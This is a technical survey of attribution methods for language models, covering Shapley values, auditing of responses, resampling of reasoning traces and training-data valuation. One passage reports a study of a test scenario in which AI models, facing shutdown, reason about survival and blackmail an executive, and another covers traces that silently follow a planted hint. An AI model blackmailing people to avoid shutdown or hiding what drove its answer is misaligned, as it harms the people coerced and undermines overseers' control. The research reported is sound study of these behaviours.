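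Models with random weights can serve as a control for token values. Suppose a method gives 40% of the total value to a planted sentence. We can repeat the calculation on 20 copies of the model, each with different random weights. If there were no real difference between the trained model and the random ones, the chance that the trained model's figure would be higher than all 20 is at most 1 in 21, or just under 5%. If the random models give similar figures, the method is probably responding to the text or the network's design.

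Rescaling can hide this problem in a normal deletion curve. If the whole context raises a random model's score by only 0.01 nats, the curve still runs from 1 to 0 and can fall as steeply as one for a gain of 8 nats. Reporting the unscaled difference along with the area under the curve avoids this.

### What the impossibility theorems rule out

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, by Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, examines what someone can infer about a model from its attributions alone, such as whether raising an input would raise the output. The main theorem covers methods that are complete and linear. A method is complete if the attributions add up to the difference in output from the reference. It is linear if, whenever a model is a sum of separate functions of each input, an input's attribution depends only on its own function. Integrated gradients and SHAP satisfy both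 conditions.

The theorem also requires that the inputs vary continuously and that the reference lie outside the range of changes in question. The family of possible models must include functions made of a few straight pieces, a condition neural networks easily meet.

A model with one input shows why the theorem holds. Suppose its output is 0 at the reference x = 0 and 1 at the actual input x = 1. Completeness then requires x to get a score of 1. The output could rise steadily from 0 and keep rising past x = 1, or it could climb to 2 at x = 0.5 and be falling at x = 1. The score is the same in both cases, but raising x slightly above 1 increases the output in the first case and decreases it in the second. Linearity extends this construction to models with many inputs.

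The theorem states the result as a limit on any test that uses only the attributions:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

For a test meant to detect models whose output falls as x rises, sensitivity is the probability of detecting such a model, and specificity is the probability of correctly clearing one whose output rises. Both are worst-case values over all models in the family. A coin flip gives 0.5 for each, and by the theorem, no test based on the attributions can guarantee a better combination.

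A worst-case result doesn't show how often the methods fail in practice, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied simple random polynomials. The sign of the attribution disagreed with the sign of the slope between 25% and 50% of the time. They then trained neural networks on five tabular and three image datasets. In almost all these experiments, SHAP and integrated gradients were close to random guessing, both at predicting whether to raise or lower an input and at finding inputs that the output was sensitive to. Plain gradients and LIME sometimes did much better on the tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on the images.

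None of these experiments used language models, and the theorem doesn't directly cover removing tokens, because a token that is either present or absent has only two settings. But a similar problem still arises. An additive model in which a, b and c always contribute 2, 2 and 4 nats has the same Shapley values as the library model, yet deleting a has no effect in the library model and loses 2 nats in the additive one. The Shapley values alone therefore can't distinguish the two models.

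*Sum-of-Parts* (2023) proves another impossibility result, showing that giving each input a single value fails even for very simple functions with one group of correlated inputs. It argues that the theorem by Bilodeau and colleagues is unsurprising because that theorem concerns complex functions, which a list of single values obviously can't describe. It also proves a positive result for values assigned to groups of inputs, which supports scoring repeated facts together.

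*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves that when equally good models disagree about which of two correlated inputs matters more, no complete ranking can be faithful to all of them and also stay the same from one model to another. The proof checker Lean has verified the proof. This is a serious problem for claims about what matters in the data, but less so for explaining one particular language model, since the ranking doesn't have to hold for any other.

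Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what to find out and then testing the model directly, which can take many evaluations. For ten inputs and a limit on how fast the output can change, they calculate that about 20,000 evaluations would detect sensitivity to small changes with over 90% probability and no false alarms. Questions about deleting text are often much easier to answer. To find out whether the response depends on a particular passage, we can delete it and score the response again, which takes one forward pass.

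## Auditing outputs after the fact

An audit examines a response that a model has already given, such as a disputed summary or a harmful decision. Slow methods are practical here because there are usually few cases and no user is waiting. In the worked budget, Shapley values for 100 sentences took 2.1 hours with 473 sampled orders. That may be acceptable for one disputed answer, but not for every answer a service produces.

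### Steps of an audit

1. Fix the response. The auditor saves the exact prompt, the response, the model version and the sampling settings, since a new response may not contain the disputed statement.
2. Choose the units. Sentences are a good default, and copies of the same fact belong in one group.
3. Choose the score. If the dispute concerns one statement, the score should be that statement's log-probability. If the response gave the same information earlier, the auditor should score that passage too.
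4. Ablate. A linear surrogate such as ContextCite can produce a shortlist from a few dozen runs, and a Shapley estimator can divide the credit if the audit needs shares.
5. Check the top-ranked pieces by deleting them, first one at a time and then together. Deleting random pieces of similar length provides a comparison.
6. Record the uncertainty. Repeating step 4 with new random ablations shows how much the values vary. The report should also state how the auditor removed text.

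In the library example, these checks would show the auditor that the answer depends on the closing time being in the context, and that either of the two sentences stating it is enough. The auditor still couldn't tell from these checks which sentence the model used.

### Shapley values on a chain of thought

Reasoning traces, or chains of thought, are harder to audit because the model wrote the pieces itself and can correct or repeat them. *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* (Gao, 2023) describes an early experiment on grade-school mathematics problems. In traces that had led to correct answers, Gao changed one random number by up to 3 and let the model continue. A model that strictly followed its written steps would carry the error through to the answer. GPT-4 still answered correctly in 68% of these cases, and GPT-3.5 in 33%. On problems that GPT-4 could solve only by reasoning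 in writing, it still answered correctly in 65% of cases.

Changing one number at a time therefore reveals little about which numbers the model uses. Gao suggests that a model may read a number from several places and use the most common value. If a trace contains "23" three times, changing one copy leaves a majority of two, so each copy appears not to matter. The Shapley value gives each copy a third of the credit, because the second copy added always creates the majority and each copy is second in a third of the possible orders.

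Gao estimated these values by replacing numbers with underscores and measuring the log-probability of each later number. He scored only numbers because each additional piece doubles the computation. Credit was more spread out in more capable models. Its entropy, a measure of spread, was 0.80 nats for the oldest model and 1.13 for GPT-4, equivalent to an even split among about 2.2 and 3.1 numbers, respectively. These figures come from a single example, so they are only weak evidence of a trend.

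Readers of the post objected that a model may treat a wrong number as a typo and continue with the number it expected, as a person might. They also argued that copying a number takes almost no computation, so the model ignoring a faulty copy doesn't show that the written reasoning is irrelevant. One reader suggested replacing a number and all its later repetitions together, which is the same remedy as grouping duplicate facts.

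### Resampling from a sentence onward

Instead of damaging a trace, an auditor can let the model write a different one. Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Anchors*, cut a trace just before a sentence and let the model continue 100 times from there. They also let it continue 100 times with the sentence kept. The sentence's importance is the difference between the two distributions of final answers:

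importance(i) = KL(answers when a different sentence replaces i ‖ answers when i is kept)

The replaced condition includes only continuations whose new sentence differs in meaning from the original. Otherwise, a sentence that the model nearly always writes would seem unimportant because resampling would usually produce it again. Suppose the model answers correctly 80% of the time with the sentence and 40% without it, and there is only one possible wrong answer. The sentence's importance, measured by KL divergence, is 0.4 · ln(0.4/0.8) + 0.6 · ln(0.6/0.2), or 0.38 nats. KL divergence is never negative, so the auditor has to look at the answers to see whether the sentence helped.

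*Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) scores a step by the average reward after it minus the average reward before it, so the score can be positive or negative. The reward can be 1 for a correct answer, or 1 for the same answer as in the original trace. Auditing a wrong answer requires the second kind of reward, because the aim is to explain what the model did.

Bogdan and colleagues studied DeepSeek's R1-Distill-Qwen-14B on ten difficult mathematics problems that it solved between 25% and 75% of the time. They used one correct and one incorrect trace for each problem, and the traces averaged 144 sentences and 4,208 tokens. Sentences that state a plan or express doubt influenced the answer more than sentences that recall facts or calculate. R1-Distill-Llama-8B showed a similar pattern.

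An older test interrupts the trace and forces the model to answer immediately. By that test, calculations matter most, because the model often can't give the answer until it has done them. But an earlier plan may have made the calculation almost inevitable. In one trace, the model had to find how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. It was heading towards 20, counting four binary digits for each of the five 6s, although the leading 6 needs only three. In sentence 13, the model proposed converting the number to decimal first, and its chance of reaching the correct answer, 19, rose sharply. Forcing an immediate answer missed the importance of that sentence because the model had not yet done the conversion.

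With 100 continuations, the standard error of an answer's frequency is at most 5 percentage points. If only ten of them contain a sentence with a different meaning, the standard error for those ten can reach 16 points, and Bogdan and colleagues warn that such estimates are unreliable. They also compared resampling with a second method, which blocks attention to each sentence and measures the effect on later ones. The two methods' results correlated positively in 19 of 20 traces, but the average rank correlation was only 0.20. Some of this disagreement is expected, since blocking attention measures direct effects and resampling also includes indirect ones.

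Resampling every sentence of an average trace takes about 14,400 continuations. If each is half as long as the trace, the model has to generate 30 million tokens. Running the continuations one after another would take 67 hours, even at the 8 milliseconds per token that the worked budget assumes for the smaller model, so an auditor would run many of them in parallel.

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (2026) tests how special such turning points are by comparing continuations from a point in a trace with fresh attempts that use the same total computation. Only 1 of 178 cases had a point in the trace whose value fresh computation could not reproduce. This weakens the claim that certain sentences are irreplaceable. It doesn't affect an audit of a single trace, because a sentence can have changed that trace's outcome even if a fresh attempt would have succeeded just as often.

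### Content that comes back

When a sentence is resampled, the model may drop it and then write the same thing three sentences later. In *Thought Branches*, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025) therefore keep resampling until the content no longer reappears. The number of rounds this takes is the sentence's resilience. They then calculate the sentence's importance using only continuations in which nothing similar appears anywhere later.

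They applied this to a test scenario in which an AI assistant reads company emails and learns that an executive who is having an affair is about to shut it down. For each of four models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-235B, they took 20 traces that ended in blackmail and ran 100 continuations per sentence. Many traces included statements about survival, such as "My primary goal is survival." These statements disappeared after about one to four rounds, fewer than any other type of sentence, and their importance was only about 0.001 to 0.003. Sentences that planned the blackmail had more influence. All types had scored about equally on the simpler measure, which ignores later repetition.

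Selecting continuations could distort this comparison. If a continuation never mentions a blackmail plan, the model probably decided against blackmail for some other reason. This probably exaggerates the importance of plans, but it doesn't readily explain why statements about survival score so low. Macar and colleagues also caution that the model's internal computation may involve self-preservation that the text doesn't show.

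They found that handwritten edits are a poor substitute for resampling. Inserted sentences of doubt or ethical concern hardly changed the rate of blackmail when they were written by a person or taken from another trace. Sentences with similar meaning that the model itself produced at that point had much larger effects, and some eliminated blackmail entirely. The model probably would not have written the altered numbers in Gao's experiment either, so that experiment may underestimate how much the model relies on its reasoning.

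Sometimes no single sentence is decisive. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter DeepSeek model multiple-choice questions with a hint towards a wrong answer, and selected 40 traces that followed the hint without mentioning it. They copied the opening of each trace into a prompt without the hint and let the model continue 100 times. The model chose the hinted answer more often as the copied opening got longer, and the rise was usually gradual. An auditor looking for one sentence with a high score would miss this influence, so testing openings of increasing length is also worthwhile.

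Macar and colleagues consider resampling better suited to later analysis than to live monitoring because it takes a lot of computation. To study general patterns, they use more traces and resample less from each one. In a study of how Qwen3-8B screens job applicants, they generated 500 traces for each version of a résumé, resampled once from each sentence, and averaged the effects over groups of similar sentences. Sentences that called a candidate overqualified were among those that most increased the chance of rejection.

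### High scores on whitespace and punctuation

Token-level scores can point to text that seems meaningless. In *Interpreting Model Reasoning Through Behavioral Counterfactuals*, Im, Oldfield and colleagues (2026) asked two models whether the author of a personal story was in the wrong. Some prompts included a remark that the user thought the author was in the wrong. The remark lowered accuracy from 76.2% to 72.6% for Gemma-4-E4B and from 72.3% to 62.5% for an 8-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. A keyword search followed by manual checks found that Gemma mentioned the remark in only 4 of 500 responses and DeepSeek in 113.

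To locate the remark's influence, Im and colleagues kept each response fixed and compared the model's predictions with and without the remark. They trained a small network to edit the model's internal vectors halfway through its layers, so that the predictions under one prompt moved towards those under the other. They then used integrated gradients to divide the improvement among the edits at each token. Many of the highest scores fell on whitespace, punctuation and the words of the question.

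The evidence is stronger for whitespace than for punctuation. Im and colleagues counted how often each kind of token ranked in the top 5% of its text, so a token with no special role should rank that high about 5% of the time. In Gemma, four-space indents ranked that high 29.5% of the time and double line breaks 23.1%. In DeepSeek, full stops did so 5.3% of the time and commas 4.3%, which is close to chance. These marks are among the most frequent high-scoring tokens in DeepSeek mainly because they are common.

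Im and colleagues also tested the original models directly by copying internal vectors from one prompt's run into the other's. Copying them at whitespace tokens closed 11.4% of the gap between Gemma's predictions. Copying them at both the filler tokens and the question closed 16.2% of the gap for Gemma and 19.3% for DeepSeek. In all these tests, the effect was 2.3 to 8.1 times as large at the selected positions as at random ones. The selected positions therefore carry some of the remark's influence, but copying their vectors leaves most of the gap open.

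An auditor may conclude that the model stores information at these positions, since attention can copy it there from earlier tokens. The scores don't show that the spaces themselves matter or that deleting them would change the answer. With removal methods, punctuation may also score high because the altered text is unusual. Deleting a token and copying its internal vector test different claims, so an auditor should state which was done. Im and colleagues studied only one task and one kind of remark, so other influences may act through other tokens.

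### When the model returns only text

If a system returns only text, one response before a change and one after it are not enough for a comparison, because sampling alone can make them differ. Rauba, Wei and van der Schaar (2025), in *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models*, propose distribution-based sensitivity analysis, which compares whole sets of responses:

1. Replace one token with one of its nearest neighbours in an embedding space, where similar words are close together.
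2. Collect several responses to the original prompt and several to the changed one.
3. Convert each response into a vector that represents its meaning.
4. Compute the energy distance between the two sets and a p-value, the probability of a difference at least this large if the change had no effect.
5. Average the results over several neighbours and over repeated occurrences of the token.

The energy distance is

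E = 2A − B − C

where A is the average distance between a response from one set and a response from the other, and B and C are the average distances within each set. Suppose the model in the library example answers "nine" 60% of the time and otherwise says that it doesn't know. Changing "close" to "open" in the question lowers the share of "nine" to 10%. If different answers have distance 1 and identical answers 0, A is 0.58, B is 0.48 and C is 0.18, so E is 0.5. With 20 responses per set, two sets from the same prompt would still give about 0.05 on average, so small values mean little.

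This measures sensitivity to a change in wording, not what a token contributes compared with its absence. It also takes a lot of computation. With three neighbours per token and 20 responses per neighbour, a 100-token prompt needs about 6,000 responses.

In an example about a legal contract, "agreement" and "California" had large effects, while "product" had little effect. In a clinical example, none of the five highest-scoring words had a statistically significant effect, which Rauba and colleagues interpret as evidence that the model is stable. But a test with a small sample can miss a real effect. Conversely, testing 100 irrelevant tokens at the usual 5% threshold would produce about five false alarms.

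The token rankings for the clinical prompt differed widely among seven models, with rank correlations from −0.07 to 0.44. The models may respond to different words, but noisy measurements would produce the same disagreement. Repeating the analysis on one model would distinguish between these explanations, and an auditor should do this before relying on a ranking.

### Scoring the parts of a programming request

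*Toward Explaining Large Language Models in Software Engineering Tasks* (Vitale, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) presents FeatureSHAP, a tool that groups tokens into meaningful parts before scoring them. Separate scores for "case", "-" and "sensitive" are of little use to a programmer who wants to know whether a requirement affected the output. FeatureSHAP uses a language model to split written requests into requirements and a parser to split code into statements. It then deletes parts, generates new outputs and compares them with the original output. For generated code, it compares wording, syntax and data flow.

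The splitting step adds some uncertainty. Over ten repetitions, a request's most common split appeared 86% of the time on average, but only 20% of the time for some requests. An auditor can avoid this variation by saving one split and reusing it.

Vitale and colleagues compared FeatureSHAP with TokenSHAP, the token-level method by Horovicz and Goldshmidt. They inserted an irrelevant sentence into each request, kept only the cases where the output stayed exactly the same, and measured the sentence's share of the total value. The results for code generation with GPT-4.1-nano were:

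| Measure | FeatureSHAP | TokenSHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Average share given to the irrelevant sentence | 2.9% | 10.2% |
| Altered prompts per request, average over models | 7 | 142 |
| Time per request | 15 s | 51 s |
| Price per request | $0.002 | $0.015 |

The savings are convincing, but the test of fidelity favours FeatureSHAP. Vitale and colleagues set the sampling ratio to zero, so FeatureSHAP deletes only one part at a time and is in effect a leave-one-out method. Deleting the whole irrelevant sentence restores the original request, and the test includes only cases where that request gives the same output. FeatureSHAP must therefore give the sentence the lowest value, apart from ties and random variation. TokenSHAP deletes single words from the sentence, and the broken sentence that remains may change the output.

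In a harder version of the test, Vitale and colleagues inserted a requirement from another task. They also asked GPT-5-mini to estimate the importance of each part without running ablations. It assigned the misplaced requirement between 1.4% and 3.1% of the total importance, about as little as FeatureSHAP did. A reader can spot such a requirement without knowing anything about the model being examined, so passing the test is little evidence that a method can rank the requirements that do matter.

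Vitale and colleagues also surveyed 37 people from their academic network, including 18 doctoral students, 8 master's students and 7 industry professionals. Each participant rated six explanations on a scale from 1 to 5. The median was 4 for both faithfulness and usefulness, although one code-generation example had a median of 3 for faithfulness. Participants could judge whether the highlighted parts seemed important, but not whether the model had relied on them. They also saw no token-level or random highlights for comparison. One participant worried about accepting code that handled the highlighted requirements well while overlooking problems with the others.

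## Valuing training data and weighting training tokens

A model's behaviour depends on its training data as well as on the context that an audit examines. To value training examples, we let S be a set of them and F(S) the test accuracy of a model trained on S. The formulas stay the same, but each evaluation of F takes a training run instead of a forward pass.

Suppose we fine-tune the 8-billion-parameter model from the worked budget on 1,000 examples of 200 tokens each, for three passes. At six operations per parameter per token, one run takes 72 seconds. Leave-one-out needs 1,001 runs, or about 20 hours. Permutation sampling with 200 orders needs 200,000 runs on sets half as large on average, which takes 83 days.

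### Data Shapley and leave-one-out

Data Shapley, which Ghorbani and Zou proposed in 2019, gives each training example its Shapley value. Wang, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Helpful or Harmful Data?*, write it as an average over set sizes. Let Δₖ(i) be the average change in accuracy when example i joins a random set of k other examples. Then

φ(i) = [Δ₀(i) + Δ₁(i) + … + Δₙ₋₁(i)] / n

Leave-one-out uses only the last term, Δₙ₋₁(i). For sentence a in the library example, the three terms are 2, 4 and 0, so the Shapley value is 2 and the leave-one-out value is 0.

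The last term is usually small, because one more example rarely makes much difference to a model trained on hundreds of others. It is also noisy. Wang and colleagues placed the same 50 examples in several training sets of 500. Leave-one-out values had an average size of 0.0005 and a standard deviation of 0.0019 across training sets. For Shapley values, the figures were 0.0012 and 0.0006. By Chebyshev's inequality, the probability of getting the wrong sign is at most the variance divided by the squared mean. With these averages, that limit is about 0.26 for Shapley values and about 14 for leave-one-out, which is uninformative because a probability can't exceed 1.

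Part of the noise comes from measuring accuracy on a small test set. SST-2, a collection of film review sentences, has 872 test sentences, so one more correct answer raises accuracy by 0.0011. One of its training sentences, labeled positive, begins "it's not going to be everyone's bag of popcorn". Its Shapley value was negative in all five training sets of 2,000 and averaged −0.0019. Its leave-one-out value was negative in two of the sets and averaged 0.0002, which amounts to one extra correct answer over all five.

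Wang and colleagues counted an example as unstable if its value changed sign in any of five training sets. The percentages of unstable examples were:

| Dataset | Leave-one-out, 1,000 examples | Shapley, 1,000 | Leave-one-out, 2,000 | Shapley, 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2 (film reviews) | 38% | 50% | 90% | 46% |
| Rotten Tomatoes (film reviews) | 100% | 28% | 100% | 44% |
| MRPC (paraphrases) | 92% | 36% | 90% | 48% |
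| RTE (whether one text implies another) | 98% | 54% | 78% | 66% |

Five coin flips would include both heads and tails 94% of the time, so the sign of a leave-one-out value is often close to random. The exception is SST-2 with 1,000 examples, where leave-one-out could look stable because many values are exactly zero, which the count treats as positive. Shapley values are clearly steadier overall, but their sign still changed for between a quarter and two thirds of the examples, so one negative value is a weak reason to delete an example.

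A theoretical result helps explain the difference. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2026), in *An Asymptotic Analysis of the Shapley Value for Dataset Valuation*, study what happens as the number of data sources grows. They assume that performance depends smoothly on the mix of data. If all sources are the same size, adding one to k others changes performance by roughly c/k, where c measures how its data differ from the rest in ways that affect performance. Averaging over all set sizes gives, for I sources,

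φ ≈ (c/I) · (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/(I − 1))

With 1,000 sources, the Shapley value is 0.0075c and the leave-one-out effect is about 0.001c. Both have the sign of c, and they rank sources of equal size identically. In this approximation, the Shapley value therefore measures the same thing as leave-one-out, but with a signal more than seven times as strong. The approximation error shrinks in proportion to 1/I, only slightly faster than the Shapley value, so the error may still matter with 1,000 sources.

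### A kernel in place of training

FreeShap, the method that Wang and colleagues propose, keeps permutation sampling but replaces each training run with a short calculation. Fine-tuning usually moves the weights only slightly, so the model's output changes almost linearly with them. In that case, what matters about an example is its gradient, meaning how the output for that example responds to each weight of the pretrained model. The kernel K(x, x′) is the dot product of two such gradients, and the prediction for a test input x after training on S is

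f(x) = K(x, S) · K(S, S)⁻¹ · Y

where Y lists the labels in S.

Suppose a training example with label 1 has gradient (2, 0), another with label −1 has gradient (0, 1), and the test input has gradient (1, 1). With only the first example, the prediction is 2/4 = 0.5. With both, it is 2/4 − 1/1 = −0.5, so adding the second example changes the predicted label from 1 to −1. Neither prediction requires training. FreeShap computes the kernel for all pairs of examples once, then uses the matching rows and columns for each subset. When an example joins the subset, it updates the previous inverse instead of computing a new one.

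To test the approximation, Wang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT repeatedly on subsets of 500 examples and estimated Shapley values from 200 orderings of the examples. FreeShap's correlation with these values was between 0.57 and 0.84 over four datasets, compared with 0.28 to 0.68 for an alternative that trains for a single pass over the data. The reference values are themselves noisy estimates, which lowers both sets of correlations.

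FreeShap's values help find wrong labels. The researchers flipped 10% of the labels, then inspected the examples starting with the lowest values. In seven of eight experiments with BERT and RoBERTa, FreeShap found the flipped labels clearly sooner than three other methods, and in the eighth it was about equally fast. This evidence is unusually direct because the researchers knew which labels were wrong.

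The evidence that FreeShap helps choose training data is weaker. With BERT on Rotten Tomatoes, training on the 2% of examples with the highest FreeShap values raised accuracy by 19.5 percentage points over no training, while training on a random 2% raised it by 19.7. With 10% of the examples, the gains were 22.2 points for FreeShap and 15.3 for random selection. Removing the examples with the lowest FreeShap values didn't consistently beat the other methods. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because FreeShap stops adding examples once more of them would change accuracy little, so its values mostly reflect how examples affect small training sets.

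### Credit along a single training run

In-Run Data Shapley (2025) measures how much each example helped during the one training run that took place, rather than how models trained on other subsets would perform. *AlphaToken* (Liu, Wu and Du, 2026) derives the method's first-order term for tokens, and the same steps apply to examples.

At one training step, the weights are θ, example i in the batch has loss gradient gᵢ, and the learning rate is η. If only the examples in S contributed, the new weights would be

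θ(S) = θ − η · Σ gᵢ, summed over S

The score of S is the resulting fall in the loss L on a validation set, which is data kept out of training. Let G be the gradient of L at θ. For a small step, the fall is approximately the dot product of G with the distance moved:

L(θ) − L(θ(S)) ≈ G · (θ − θ(S)) = η · Σ G · gᵢ

This is a sum with one term per example. Each example adds the same amount whenever it joins, so its Shapley value for the step is its own term:

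φ(i) = η · (G · gᵢ)

Adding these values over all steps gives the example's total. If η is 0.1 and G is (1, 2), an example with gradient (3, 1) gets 0.5 and one with gradient (2, −2) gets −0.2. Training on the second example moves the weights in a direction that raises the validation loss.

The first-order approximation ignores interactions between examples in a batch, including duplicates. Suppose a model has a single weight, θ = 1, the loss is θ²/2 for validation and for each of two identical training examples, and η is 0.5. The first-order term gives each example 0.5, for a total of 1, although the validation loss was only 0.5 to begin with. Training on one example lowers that loss by 0.375 and training on both lowers it by 0.5, so the exact Shapley values are 0.25 each. A second-order version of In-Run Data Shapley includes the curvature and would be exact here. Real training steps are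 much smaller, which reduces the error.

If the two copies appear in successive steps, the first gets 0.5 credit and moves the weight to 0.5. This halves both gradients, so the second copy gets only 0.125. As with Progressive Inference, which follows a single order of tokens, one run gives more credit to whichever copy comes first. Repeated passes in shuffled order would partly even this out.

Storing a separate gradient for every example would take 16 GB each for the 8-billion-parameter model, but the dot products don't require this. In a linear layer, one token's gradient is the outer product of an error vector δ and an input vector h, so the dot product of two gradients is

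(δ · δ′) × (h · h′)

For example, with δ = (1, 2), h = (3, 1), δ′ = (2, 0) and h′ = (1, 1), this gives 2 × 4 = 8, the same as multiplying the two full matrices entry by entry and adding the products. When each vector has 4,096 numbers, two dot products of that length replace one over almost 17 million entries. The validation examples can go through the model in the same batch, so an ordinary backward pass produces all the vectors.

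### Counting only the examples that can matter

Some models use only a few training examples for each prediction. A nearest-neighbour classifier, for instance, uses those most similar to the input. In *Local Shapley*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) call the examples that can affect a prediction its support set, and compute Shapley values within that set. All other examples get a value of zero for that prediction. A support set of 10 examples has 1,024 subsets to train on, however large the full dataset is.

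Different predictions can share subsets. If one test input depends on examples 1, 2 and 3 and another on 2, 3 and 4, each has eight subsets, but they share four, so 12 training runs are enough instead of 16. Yang and colleagues prove that no correct method can train on fewer distinct subsets, and their algorithm trains on each exactly once. For larger support sets, they sample subsets and also reuse the trained models.

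If examples outside the support set have some influence, the error in a given example's value is at most half of their combined effect on its marginal contributions. The factor is one half because an outside example comes before the given example in half of all orders. The bound is useful only if the outside examples' individual effects are small and their combined effect is no larger than the sum of those effects.

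With a nearest-neighbour classifier on 1,000 images of handwritten digits, the sampling version took 88 seconds using support sets of 10, while sampling over the full dataset took 59 hours. The two sets of values had a correlation of 0.84. The method did less well with a graph neural network, a model that classifies papers using the papers they cite, where the correlation was 0.52 and the time fell from 56 hours to two.

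Yang and colleagues also ran In-Run Data Shapley on the graph network. It took under three minutes, but its scores had a correlation of only 0.34 with the full Shapley values. A network trained on the top 5% of examples by In-Run score reached 37% accuracy, compared with 79% for the examples Local Shapley ranked highest. Both tests are better suited to Local Shapley because they concern retraining on subsets, while In-Run Data Shapley measures contributions to a single run on all the data. The results still show that an example that helped during a full run may be a poor choice for a small training set.

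Local Shapley has not been tried on language models, and it isn't obvious what the support set would be, because every fine-tuning example changes weights that all predictions share. Yang and colleagues suggest using the nearest examples in the model's embedding space. This calls for caution, because in their own experiments the correlation fell to 0.14 when they chose the graph network's support sets by the rule for decision trees.

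The methods have reached very different scales on language models:

| Method | What each value requires | Largest language model tested |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled retraining | many fine-tuning runs | BERT, with 1,000 examples |
| FreeShap | one kernel for all examples | Llama2-13B, with 1,000 examples |
| First-order in-run values | gradient products during one run | a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model, for tokens |
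| Local Shapley | training on small subsets | none |

Wang and colleagues tested FreeShap only on classification tasks, with datasets of up to 25,000 examples. They say that extending it to generated text would be difficult.

### Choosing response tokens

A language model's training loss is a sum over response tokens, so the first-order term also applies to single tokens. A token's value is the dot product of its loss gradient with the validation gradient. During fine-tuning, AlphaToken keeps the half of each batch's response tokens with the highest such values and masks the loss on the rest. The masked tokens remain as context, but the model isn't trained to predict them.

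Fine-tuning on one task often damages other abilities, so AlphaToken adds a second objective. The original training data are usually unavailable, and Liu and colleagues instead penalize movement away from the original weights θ⁰:

½ · Σⱼ Fⱼ · (θⱼ − θ⁰ⱼ)²

Fⱼ is large if small changes to weight j strongly affect the original model's predictions. The stability part of a token's value is positive if learning from the token would move important weights back towards their original values. This part is zero for every token at the first step, because no weights have moved yet.

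AlphaToken also credits a token for its influence on predictions up to 32 tokens later, which it estimates from attention weights. This credit doesn't follow from the Shapley derivation, because masking a token's loss leaves the token in the context, where it can still influence later predictions.

Liu and colleagues fine-tuned three models on programming problems. They measured programming with HumanEval and other abilities with four general tests, and averaged the two results into an overall score:

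| Model | General tests, all tokens | General tests, AlphaToken | Overall, all tokens | Overall, AlphaToken | Overall, best other method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 40.3 | 45.5 | 42.5 | 44.7 | 43.2 |
| Gemma-3-4B | 45.2 | 50.3 | 52.0 | 56.2 | 53.4 |
| Qwen-3.5-9B | 61.9 | 66.3 | 68.9 | 72.6 | 70.1 |

Most of AlphaToken's improvement over training on all tokens comes from forgetting less. On HumanEval, it gained about three points with Gemma and Qwen but lost 0.6 with Llama. It also had the best overall scores, by 1.5 to 1.8 points, when the models learned from pairs of preferred and rejected responses.

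A control experiment with Gemma gives the best evidence that the ranking matters. The model scored 56.2 overall after training on the highest-valued half of the tokens, 48.8 after training on a random half, and 42.6 after training on the lowest-valued half, which is slightly below its score of 43.3 before fine-tuning.

The formula may not need every part. Without the stability objective, the overall score was 56.1, which differs from the full formula's score by less than the variation between runs. That objective mainly trades programming ability for general ability. Removing the credit for later predictions lowered the score by 1.5 points, so the credit helps in practice even though the derivation doesn't justify it.

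### Choosing parts of a reasoning trace

AlphaToken's values depend on validation performance. Another approach asks which parts of a reasoning trace influenced its final answer, and trains only on those. Wang, Liu and Ren (2026), in *Segment-Level Attribution for Selective Learning of Long Reasoning Traces*, split traces at phrases such as "Wait" and "Alternatively". They use integrated gradients to give each token a value for its effect on the correct answer, then calculate two numbers for a segment of N tokens:

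strength = (sum of absolute values) / √N

consistency = |sum of values| / (sum of absolute values)

Suppose a segment has four tokens with values 0.3, −0.2, 0.2 and −0.1. Its strength is 0.8/2 = 0.4 and its consistency is 0.2/0.8 = 0.25. A segment with four values of 0.2 has the same strength but a consistency of 1. The method keeps the strongest segments until they account for 70% of the total strength, then drops any with a consistency above 0.8. It would drop the second segment even though every token in it supports the correct answer. Wang and colleagues argue that such segments often just restate an answer or explain something obvious, while mixed values suggest that the model is comparing alternatives.

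They chose integrated gradients over leave-one-out because later segments often repeat earlier ones. But unlike resampling, integrated gradients holds the written trace fixed, so it can't measure how an early segment affected what the model wrote next.

The researchers trained on solutions to 817 mathematics problems and tested on six benchmarks. The method kept about a third of the segments in the models' own traces, and these segments held 45% of the tokens. The researchers compared several ways to choose which parts count towards the loss for a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model. In the table, "greedy" means the model always picks the most likely token, and "sampled" means it draws each token at random according to its probability.

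| Parts the model learns from | Accuracy, greedy | Accuracy, sampled | Tokens per answer, greedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole trace | 44.8% | 50.9% | 16,520 |
| Random third of segments | 45.1% | 50.8% | 15,138 |
| Everything up to the first correct answer | 46.2% | 51.0% | 15,238 |
| Tokens with the largest absolute values | 46.1% | 50.8% | 14,612 |
| Strong segments | 46.9% | 51.4% | 14,715 |
| Strong segments with mixed values | 46.9% | 51.7% | 13,506 |

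The accuracy gains are small. With greedy output, the average rose by 2.1 points, but four more correct answers on one 30-problem competition contributed 2.2 points by themselves. With sampling, which averages over many more answers, the gain was 0.8 points. Two 7-billion-parameter models gained 0.3 and 1.6 points with sampling. Shorter answers are a more consistent benefit, with length falling by 3% to 18% across all models and settings.

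Deleting the unimportant segments from the training text, instead of masking their loss, reduced the smaller model's accuracy to 43.9% with greedy decoding and 49.2% with sampling. A segment can therefore be useful as context even if the model gains little from imitating it.

### Credit for tokens in reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a model writes its own responses and learns from a reward for each. A common method compares several responses to the same problem. If one of four responses is correct and gets a reward of 1 while the others get 0, the average reward is 0.25, and the correct response has an advantage of 0.75 (its reward minus the average). Every token in that response gets the same advantage, so training reinforces an irrelevant remark as strongly as the decisive step.

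Outcome-grounded advantage reshaping gives more of the advantage to tokens that influence the final answer. One simple way to do this is to multiply each token's advantage by its influence divided by the average influence. If four tokens each start with an advantage of 0.75 and have influences of 0, 1, 3 and 0, the average influence is 1 and their advantages become 0, 0.75, 2.25 and 0. The total stays at 3, but all of it goes to the two tokens that influenced the answer.

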